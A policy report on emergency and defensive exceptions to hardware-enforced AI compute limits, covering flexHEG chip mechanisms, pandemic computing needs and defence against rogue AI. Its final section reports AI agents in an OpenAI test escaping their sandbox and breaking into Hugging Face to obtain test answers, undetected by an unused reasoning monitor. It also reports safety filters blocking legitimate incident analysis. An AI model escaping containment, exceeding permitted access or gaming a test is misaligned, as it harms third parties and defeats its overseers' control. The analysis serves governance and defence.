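# Emergency and defensive exceptions to automatically enforced limits on AI compute

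## How a compute limit enforces itself, and what counts as an exception

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power, or compute, that may go into artificial intelligence (AI). Several groups of researchers have proposed that states adopt one, mostly because they worry that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control or give one state a decisive advantage over the rest. They chose to limit compute because the most advanced systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make, which makes chips easier to find and count than ideas or researchers.

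Some proposals would build the compute limit into the chips, which would block a forbidden computation or stop working altogether without an official deciding the individual case. Automatic enforcement makes it hard to cheat but also hard to make allowances, which is why there is interest in exceptions. An exception is a permission, written into the agreement itself, to exceed the limit for a stated reason such as a pandemic.

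### Three ways to set the ceiling

Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training creates or changes an AI model and may take months on thousands of chips. Inference runs an existing model, for instance to answer a user's question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

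An agreement can cap the total number of operations in a training run, the speed of a computing system in FLOP per second, or the number of chips in one place. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the running time. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for measuring compute, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

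Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification, and found that four of them give figures. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

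| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Lower level | Other ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

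The strictest ceiling is a thousand times lower than the loosest, so a training run that would need an exception under one proposal may be routine under another. Both models above exceed the limit of Scher and colleagues but stay below the other three proposals' ceilings on total training. Their developers might still need a licence under two of those three, because Miotti and colleagues also require one for computing systems with the speed of roughly 100 H100s or more, and Aguirre requires one from roughly 1,000. Scher and colleagues separately cap post-training, the further training of an existing model, at 10^23 FLOP. Their plan would keep inference on existing models legal.

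A limit on computing speed, unlike a limit on total compute, sets a minimum time for a run of a given size. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes a little under four months at Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, and more than three years at the 10^19 proposed by Miotti and colleagues. A government could therefore be permitted a run of that size and still get the result too late to help in an emergency.

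All of these figures would soon change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a ceiling must come down over time to keep covering the same dangers. An urgent project that fits under the ceiling one year may not fit the next, although the same progress should also reduce the compute the project needs.

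### What happens inside the chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the design that shows most clearly how a chip could enforce such a figure. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned three papers on it, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic parts. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, the guarantee processor, and everything going to or from the AI chip passes through it. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys that the device uses to prove its identity. The circuit can also permanently ruin the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

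To enforce a ceiling on training, the guarantee processor has to know how many operations have gone into a model. Counting is harder than it sounds, because a large run spreads over thousands of chips that keep passing half-finished results to one another. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a log that travels with the data:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor opens a session with a count of zero.
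2. The guarantee processor adds the operations of its own chip to that count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which has a separate entry for every chip whose work has fed into the data.
4. The guarantee processor at the other end copies the entries it lacks. Where it already has an entry, it keeps the higher figure.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations, and a second chip adds 1,000 and sends the result back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running figure would come to 5,000 because it would count the first chip's 2,000 twice. The log for a cluster of a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

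A developer could try to evade the ceiling by stopping a run just below it, exporting the half-trained model and feeding it back in as if it were fresh training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that either an auditor vouch for the origin of incoming data or the system delay its entry. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 this way would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The system could still admit small amounts of unexplained data, as long as it keeps a tally of them.

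Given a reliable count, the guarantee processor blocks any operation that would take a training run past the ceiling, including one that merges the results of two smaller runs.

The ceiling is one line in a ruleset, a signed set of rules that the guarantee processor applies to each computation. In the scheme described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the manufacturer loads each device during assembly with the public keys of the approvers, probably major states or groups of states. The device then accepts a new ruleset only with the approvers' cryptographic signatures, and the number required is negotiable. Each ruleset expires after a set period, for example three months, measured by a clock on the device. If the owner has not installed a successor by then, the device either locks or falls back to a baseline ruleset,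 a short list of computations that it always permits. If the approvers cannot agree on a successor, some of them can sign an extension of the old ruleset so that the disagreement does not disable chips worldwide.

The whole scheme depends on the expiry date, because the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and could block a "stop" message. A permission that expires by itself needs no such message, which is why Petrie and colleagues regard expiry as the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

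Expiry also makes tightening a rule slower than loosening it. Owners can keep using the old ruleset until it expires, even after the approvers sign a stricter one. They have a strong incentive to install a looser ruleset immediately, and Petrie and Aarne note that signed files can reach a device by any channel, even without an internet connection. In an emergency, the approvers would therefore cause far more of the delay than the chips.

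### Agreements that only verify

The same hardware can support a milder arrangement, which Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement. Here the guarantee processors only produce receipts, which a state can use to prove that none of its models took more than the agreed amount of compute, without revealing how it built them. Nothing physically prevents a state from breaking the limit, but the other states would notice the breach or the missing proof and would retaliate, most likely by dropping the limit themselves.

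Under an agreement that relies on verification, a government facing an emergency can start a forbidden run immediately and defend the decision while the run is under way. It will face political consequences, perhaps severe ones. Under automatic enforcement, the government cannot start the run at all, however good its reasons. An exception clause is therefore more necessary when enforcement is stronger.

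One reason to want the stronger kind, according to Petrie and colleagues, is that threats of punishment fail against terrorists, who are indifferent to them, and against powerful states, which can resist them. Aarne and Petrie add that a state cannot suddenly abandon rules it lacks the power to rewrite, which protects the others from an overnight collapse of the agreement. But if one state secretly learns to defeat the mechanism, they note, its rivals remain bound by their own chips and may need a long time to free themselves. On balance they expect a verification-based agreement to be more stable, provided that it deals with the dangers that prompted it. This could be read as an argument against automatic enforcement itself, and it is at least a reason to settle in advance what the remaining parties may do if another party cheats.

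The ceilings in the table don't depend on chips of this type either. Scher and colleagues would begin with human inspectors, who have continuous physical access to the chips. A government can argue with an inspector, which it can't do with an automatic limit. They would later develop mechanisms on the chip to reduce the number of inspections.

### What counts as an exception

An exception, in the strict sense, lets a party exceed the limit for a stated reason while the agreement stays in force. The trigger is the condition that somebody must show has been met before a party can use the exception. A grant is one use of the exception, with its own amount of compute, place, purpose and end date.

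An amendment to the limit is not an exception, because it changes the ceiling for everyone from then on. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to adjust their thresholds after the agreement has taken effect. If the approvers raise the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP no longer needs an exception. An ordinary licence is not an exception either. Under the plans of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre, a developer with a licence may routinely train at 10^26 FLOP, because the ceiling is ten times higher.

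A state that leaves the agreement gives up all its obligations, but with flexHEG chips it can do so only slowly, because the chips it already owns keep applying the ruleset. It has to manufacture and stockpile ordinary chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie consider this an advantage because it gives the other parties time to react.

A chip may also lock by mistake. The workload check may mistake a harmless computation for a prohibited one, or routine maintenance may set off the tamper sensor. Petrie and Aarne make it a design goal to keep both kinds of false alarm rare, which implies that some will occur. A hospital whose chips lock this way has not broken a limit and does not want to, so it needs a repair service rather than an exception. If the parties handled these faults through the exception procedure, approvers would get used to signing exceptions every week, and a genuine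 request would no longer stand out.

A guarantee processor cannot draw these distinctions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where nothing in the computation reveals whether the person behind it means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Likewise, the operation count of a training run does not show whether there is a pandemic. A grant must therefore reach the chip as a signature from someone who has examined circumstances outside it. The flexHEG design includes a licence that could serve this purpose, by which an authority signs one specific training run. But the licence restores a human decision that automatic enforcement had removed, and whoever makes that decision can make it badly or dishonestly.

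Exceptions come in two kinds, according to the harm that prompts them. An emergency exception responds to an urgent harm that the limit was never meant to address. For example, if a new respiratory virus were spreading, a group of public laboratories might want to train a model of viral proteins with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the chips would stop the run a third of the way through. The other three proposals would allow the run without an exception.

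A defensive exception permits exceeding the limit to counter a party that has broken it, or to counter a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily stop. Aarne and Petrie describe a case that would call for one. A state finds a flaw that lets it free a very large number of its own chips from the rules. It then refuses to sign any new ruleset, so it remains the only state the limit does not bind. The other states would want permission to exceed the limit to keep up, but if approval had to be unanimous, they would need the cheating state's signature.

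The two kinds of exception raise different drafting problems. In the pandemic case, the parties in principle share an interest in the result, and the extra compute can go to a narrow purpose. A defensive exception may instead provide compute for general AI capability, which is what the limit was meant to restrain.

### What exists at the end of 2026

No international agreement that caps AI compute was in force in October 2026. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that the United States and China were not worried enough to reach one.

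The hardware is further along, but only some of the components exist. Many chips already run firmware, their built-in control software, only if the manufacturer has signed it. Confidential computing, which encrypts data on the chip and lets the device prove how it is configured, was on the market by 2025, although Petrie and colleagues noted that it did not yet cover workloads spread over several AI chips. Petrie and Aarne listed the central parts as still to be developed: a guarantee processor that rival states could trust, a tamper-evident enclosure for data-centre chips, and software that checks workloads automatically. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that a design built into new chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips at the frontier of AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started work on the day the paper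 appeared, that would happen at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Retrofitted parts or new firmware would be quicker but less secure.

Location tracking is what companies have actually deployed, and the reason is American export control. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a program called Fleet Intelligence that collects data from chips in customers' data centres, including their location. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program became generally available in May 2026, and on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would be mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers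 who fail to comply. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, so the program covers roughly one in two hundred.

Fleet Intelligence cannot enforce a compute limit. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia built it purely for monitoring and, to calm fears of a hidden kill switch, gave it no way to disable a chip. Proving where a chip is located is also much less demanding than checking what it computes. Petrie and colleagues point out that location checks require only that a device can reliably prove its identity.

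The United States may soon require such tracking by law. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would give the government 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. A related measure is already in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an interim rule of 16 November aimed at a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres abroad.

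Petrie and colleagues had expected export controls to prompt the first moves towards flexHEG, and these steps fit that expectation. They all concern where American chips go and who may use them. None of them makes a chip count the operations in a training run or enforces a limit that the United States has accepted for itself.

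## Would a limit block a pandemic response?

An automatic limit could harm a pandemic response only if responders needed a computation that the limit forbids. Most proposed limits apply to training AI models, and medical researchers use computers for many other things. During COVID-19, researchers were offered free use of supercomputers, and their requests are fairly well documented.

### What researchers computed in 2020

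The offer came from the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the US president announced on 22 March 2020. *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' own account. IBM, the White House science office, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation set up the consortium in about a week, without formal legal agreements. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March. Fifty projects were active by 15 May, according to a Department of Energy timeline.

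The consortium grew to 43 members in North America, Europe and Asia. They offered over 600 petaflops, or 6 × 10^17 operations a second, and more than 50,000 graphics processors, which are also used to train AI models. Fewer than 2,000 H100s reach that speed when training a model. This comparison overstates the H100s' advantage, though, because supercomputer ratings usually count 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips do most of their calculations in 16 bits or fewer.

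More than 115 projects received computing time, and by the end of 2021 they had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products. A group at the University of Tennessee used simulations to pick out candidate drugs. Laboratory tests then confirmed that three already approved compounds made the live virus less infectious, and two of them went into clinical trials. A team at Mount Sinai made 35 billion predictions about drug combinations and narrowed the combinations down to about ten pairs. Researchers at Duke University simulated air flow through a ventilator shared by patients with different lungs, and used the results to seek emergency authorisation for the method.

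Brase and colleagues nevertheless describe the consortium's direct effect on the course of the pandemic as mixed. The projects closest to patients did worst. Their teams had little experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data, and had few contacts with the people running the medical response. Without contracts, the consortium was also limited to work that researchers could publish openly, which excluded much of the private effort on treatments. None of these obstacles was a shortage of compute. The record is an imperfect guide to the next pandemic because it predates large biological AI models, and researchers would probably want to train some now.

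### How large each use is

| Use | Kind of computation | Rough size in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic models | not AI | 10^13 for a state, 10^17 for every US resident individually |
| Molecular simulation | not AI | 10^22 or less for dozens of projects on one supercomputer |
| Protein structure prediction | inference | 10^17 to 10^18 per structure |
| Vaccine and drug design | mostly inference and simulation | 10^19 to process 26 million proteins |
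| Small biological model | training | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| Large biological model | training | 6 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 |
| General AI assistants | inference | 2 × 10^21 a day for 10,000 heavy users |

An epidemic model mostly tracks how many people are at each stage of an illness. One consortium project forecast hospital beds, intensive-care beds and deaths by age group for counties in California. Suppose such a model covers 58 counties, ten age groups and ten stages of illness, and performs 100 operations a day for each combination over a year. Running it 100,000 times with different assumptions takes about 2 × 10^13 operations, which an H100 could do in less than a second. A model that follows each of 330 million Americans might use 1,000 operations per person per day, so a thousand year-long runs would need about 10^17. Real programs run well below a chip's full speed, but even if these estimates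 were a thousand times too low, both models would be far below every ceiling in the proposals.

Molecular simulation is the most compute-intensive part of the work. The program calculates the forces between atoms and moves them a tiny step at a time. It doesn't learn from data, so it is not AI training. *What's New in Computing vs. COVID-19* (2020) reports that simulations on the Summit supercomputer won a special Gordon Bell Prize, a major supercomputing award, for showing how a coat of sugars shields the virus from many drugs.

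Nobody knows how much computing all the consortium's projects used, because its members never set up shared accounting. Berkeley Lab, however, published its own figure: it gave consortium projects 1.4 million node hours on its Cori supercomputer. A node is one of the thousands of computers that make up the machine. A similar machine at Argonne National Laboratory performed about 2.7 × 10^12 operations a second per node, according to specifications on the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's website. At that speed, Berkeley's allocation comes to about 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

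Structure prediction and most design work involve running an existing model. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes to an hour on a single chip. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, can score mutations in a protein absent from its training data, so researchers can apply it to a new virus immediately. This type of work takes little compute. *C3P* (2026), which presents a model of bacterial gene regulation, puts the compute needed to pass 26 million proteins through a small version of ESM2 at 8 × 10^18 operations. One H100 could do that in under six hours.

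General AI assistants can use more compute in total. A model that uses 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, or fragment of a word. If 10,000 researchers each used a million tokens a day, the model would perform 2 × 10^21 operations daily and pass 10^24 in about 16 months. These operations would not count toward a limit on training.

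### Biological models and the proposed ceilings

Developers can estimate a training run from two numbers. The usual approximation, which *ProtModernBERT* (2026) applies to older protein models, is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. In biology a token is typically one amino acid or one letter of DNA. The result is a lower bound on the true cost. For the 150-million-parameter version of ESM2, *ProtModernBERT* arrives at 9 × 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, and it gives 6 × 10^21 for an earlier model, ProtBERT. Scher and colleagues would let anybody train models of this size without asking, since their monitoring begins at 10^22.

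The largest biological models would face more restrictions. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. That is below the ceiling of 10^24 but well inside the monitored range, where Scher and colleagues require the developer to hand over the training code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement could therefore delay a pandemic project by weeks even if its training run stayed below the ceiling.

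Two biology models exceed the lowest of the four proposed numerical ceilings. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein model. Brixi and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. The other three ceilings would allow both runs, since the lowest of them is more than four times what Evo 2 used.

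The next pandemic may not require much larger biological models. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that the compute used for these models rose steeply from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. Larger models also don't always perform better. In one *C3P* test, on bacterial gene regulation, a model with 149 million parameters scored within the margin of error of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. That was a narrow test in bacteria, and a larger model may well be better at predicting how a virus will mutate.

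### A model that needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a group of public laboratories wants to respond to a new virus by training a model of viral genomes and proteins. The model is about the size of Evo 2, and training it takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit of 10^24. The laboratories have 2,000 H100 chips, each of which performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is roughly 40 per cent of the chip's rated peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

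Together the chips perform 8 × 10^17 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, which is 29 days, or 30 with a few interruptions. Under automatic enforcement, the chips would stop halfway through, around day 15. Switching to a less precise number format would speed up the run but would not bring it under the limit, because Scher and colleagues count every operation regardless of format. Doing the work secretly on the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would take the laboratories ten years.

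The other proposals would allow the run, although the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would require a licence for a cluster this fast. The laboratories could get a licence before any outbreak.

Whether the finished model would change the outcome depends on the other steps needed before patients benefit. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and Moderna settled on the sequence of its vaccine within days. It shipped the first batch for a clinical trial on 24 February, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Testing and manufacture took most of the year. If an exception had opened on 30 January, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, the 30-day run would have ended on 29 February, five days after Moderna shipped its first batch.

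The laboratories could also train a model with half the compute, which the limit allows. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite for AI in general also holds in biology, halving the compute would be like using methods seven or eight months out of date. Or they could train an existing model further on the new virus. A million coronavirus genomes of 30,000 letters each contain 3 × 10^10 tokens, so one pass through them with a model the size of Evo 2 takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The cluster in the example could do that in two and a half hours, and the total is far below the separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. In the first weeks of an outbreak, far fewer than a million genomes would be available, so most of the data for a large new model would be old data, on which the laboratories could have trained in advance.

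The argument for the exception is that vaccine designers may not be as lucky in the next pandemic as they were in 2020. Moderna could design a vaccine in days because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target. For a virus from a less familiar family, finding a design that works could be the slowest step. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of research. Trials of a failed candidate can take many months, so a model that made the first candidate more likely to work could save several times the 30 days spent on it.

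A pandemic also continues after the first vaccine is developed. The Omicron variant appeared almost two years after the original virus, and one of the consortium's projects predicted mutations and their effect on tests, vaccines and treatments. A model finished in the second month could help with every later redesign. Faster trials would make the computing time matter more. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, wants a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and 30 days is a large part of that.

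The 2020 timetable is strong evidence that laboratories would not need the exception to develop a first vaccine against a familiar kind of virus. For an unfamiliar virus or a long pandemic, the argument for an exception depends on a model with twice the compute designing noticeably better vaccines or drugs, which nobody has demonstrated. An approver should therefore ask the laboratories what they expect from the full run that they could not get from one with half the compute.

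### The same model could help someone make a pathogen

A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape the immune system helps a vaccine designer prepare for them, but it could equally help someone build such a virus. Because of this risk, Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The omission makes the published model safer but less useful to people fighting an outbreak.

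Further training can partly undo that precaution. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model then became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity, although the further training included no SARS-CoV-2. It scored only 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to write whole genomes for harmless viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

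A compute limit offers little protection here. Further training of this kind uses far less compute than the ceilings allow, and running the finished model is legal under all of them. The barrier is mostly developers' own caution. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that some AI companies were limiting how quickly the public could use AI agents with biological tools. Its interviews suggested that the safeguards often block harmless research too. In a pandemic, these restrictions could hold laboratories back well before a compute limit did, and permission to use more chips would not lift them.

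The danger does affect what an approver signs. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains something close to a pandemic exception. Its technical body may authorise exceptions for medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoes them. A new model of dangerous viruses is medical technology, but hard to call safe. The consortium's 2020 rule that all the work had to be open would be a bad one for such a model.

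### Which limits would block which uses

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training would block one item on the list, training a new biological model as large as ESM3 or Evo 2. Ceilings of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP would block no items. Negotiators would have to repeat this comparison whenever they lowered a ceiling.

Limits on speed or on the number of connected chips affect different work. The combined speed of the 2,000 H100s in the example is well below the maximums proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also discusses capping how many chips can communicate with each other, or how fast. If the cap is built into the chips or the cables, it applies to simulations as well as to training. Screening a million drug candidates would hardly be affected, since each calculation can run separately. A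 simulation like the prize-winning one, which ran on a machine with more than 27,000 graphics processors, depends on constant communication between chips and might become impossible.

Offline licensing, another mechanism that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, would interfere with nearly every use of a chip. Each chip receives a budget of operations and stops, or slows down severely, when it has used the budget up. An H100 with a budget of 10^21 FLOP would run out after about a month of steady work, whether it was training a model, answering doctors' questions or simulating a protein. The authority could renew the licence, but during a pandemic it would have to do so for thousands of chips whose owners had never wanted to train a forbidden model.

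An expired ruleset could have the same effect. If the chips locked completely, they could not run even an epidemic model. A baseline ruleset that always permits simulation and the use of existing models would let most of the response continue without anyone having to declare an emergency.

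## Does defence against a rogue AI need compute above the limit?

Defence against a rogue AI looks like a better reason for an exception than a pandemic does, because the defenders would have given up computing power that their opponent might still have. The argument runs in four steps:

1. A rogue AI may be more capable than any model that the agreement permits.
2. Defenders can stop it only with AI systems of comparable ability.
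3. Building such systems takes more compute than the limit allows.
4. An amendment to the limit would come too late.

The argument holds only if all four are true. Defenders don't need an exception if they can cope with weaker models or wait for an amendment. There was little evidence either way until July 2026, when a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into another company's computers. Both companies have published a good deal about how they responded.

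### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network. The company later recovered records of about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, which took place over four and a half days from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

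OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. As OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July, the models got out, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could already use, but more capable.

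These agents were acting against their operators' intentions, which is one of the two conditions for calling an AI system rogue. It is less clear whether they met the other, that their operators could not readily stop them. OpenAI began shutting down the tests as soon as it understood what was happening, but that was not until 19 July, six days after the last action in Hugging Face's timeline.

Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company already used a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of these alerts exposed the intrusion. The responders then used AI agents to analyse the attacker's log. In hours, the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys, which would usually have taken people days. The company contained the attack without training a new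 model, by closing the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilding the affected machines, and revoking and replacing credentials.

The responders were held up by a lack of permission rather than a lack of compute. They first sent the attack log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one published for anyone to run), and ran it on its own machines. GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the attacker, because OpenAI wrote in August that openly available models would "soon" reach comparable capabilities, which implies that they had not yet.

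OpenAI's detection was worse, and again the reason was not a shortage of compute. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had a program that reads models' written reasoning and raises an alarm, but was not running it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

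So a defender with a weaker model and sound security practice contained a stronger attacker. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a security training organisation, similarly argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its methods and the remedies were familiar.

This is only one case, and it was easy in that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. An AI system trying to survive would have hidden better and left copies of itself elsewhere. Most of the evidence also comes from the two companies involved. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the early warnings and OpenAI's response.

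### What each defensive task computes

| Task | Main computation | Effect of a limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | inference with a very capable model | none |
| Patching them | inference, software tests, human review | none |
| Detecting intrusions | ordinary software and inference | none |
| Tracing copies | searching logs and chip records, some inference | none |
| Keeping services running | little or no AI | none |
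| Adapting a model for defence | post-training | Scher and colleagues cap it at 10^23 FLOP |
| Training a stronger model | training | forbidden above the ceiling |

Only the last task clearly needs an exception. The others can take a lot of compute, but most of it is inference on existing models.

Analysing a single incident takes a modest amount of compute. Suppose each of the 17,600 actions takes up 1,000 tokens in the log, and the responders' agents read the whole log ten times with a 100-billion-parameter model. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, this requires about 3.5 × 10^19 operations. Sixteen H100s, the number that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do it in about an hour and a half.

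Defenders need a highly capable model most for finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit. If the attacker can find a flaw that the defender can't, it stays unfixed. The July agents used several flaws that nobody had known about. But when OpenAI later reviewed the affected software, its existing models found more flaws, so some of the attacker's advantage came from having looked first.

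Finding software flaws is also no longer the slowest part of fixing them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for vulnerabilities. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. A stronger model would increase the number of flaws waiting to be patched unless it also sped up those steps. It would help more against an attacker who used flaws that no permitted model could find, but nobody has shown how common such flaws are.

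Adapting an existing model to defensive work is a borderline case. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training allows about 170 billion tokens of training data, or 17 million incident reports of 10,000 tokens each. That is ample for training on documents. Developers also improve models by having them practise tasks repeatedly, which takes much more compute, and a long programme of such practice could reach the cap.

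As in a pandemic, a fixed budget of operations per chip or an expired ruleset could block even the inference that Hugging Face relied on.

### Access to restricted models

AI companies had begun to deal with the problem of permission before the July attack. They give their most capable cybersecurity tools only to selected defenders, because the same tools help attackers.

The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview were the first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic argued that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that defenders should have a head start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project admitted about 150 more organisations in June, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By 21 August, the successor model, Mythos 5, was available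 through Anthropic's security product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a specialised model in a limited preview on 7 May. In August OpenAI offered approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting the same refusals as Hugging Face.

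By the end of November OpenAI offered this access in two tiers under the name Daybreak. The Blue tier covers everyday defence such as analysing malicious software, responding to incidents and checking patches. The Red tier covers advanced security testing and vulnerability research. Only organisations can use the Red tier, and they need further approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. After approval, an administrator must still switch the access on for particular people or projects. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to customers.

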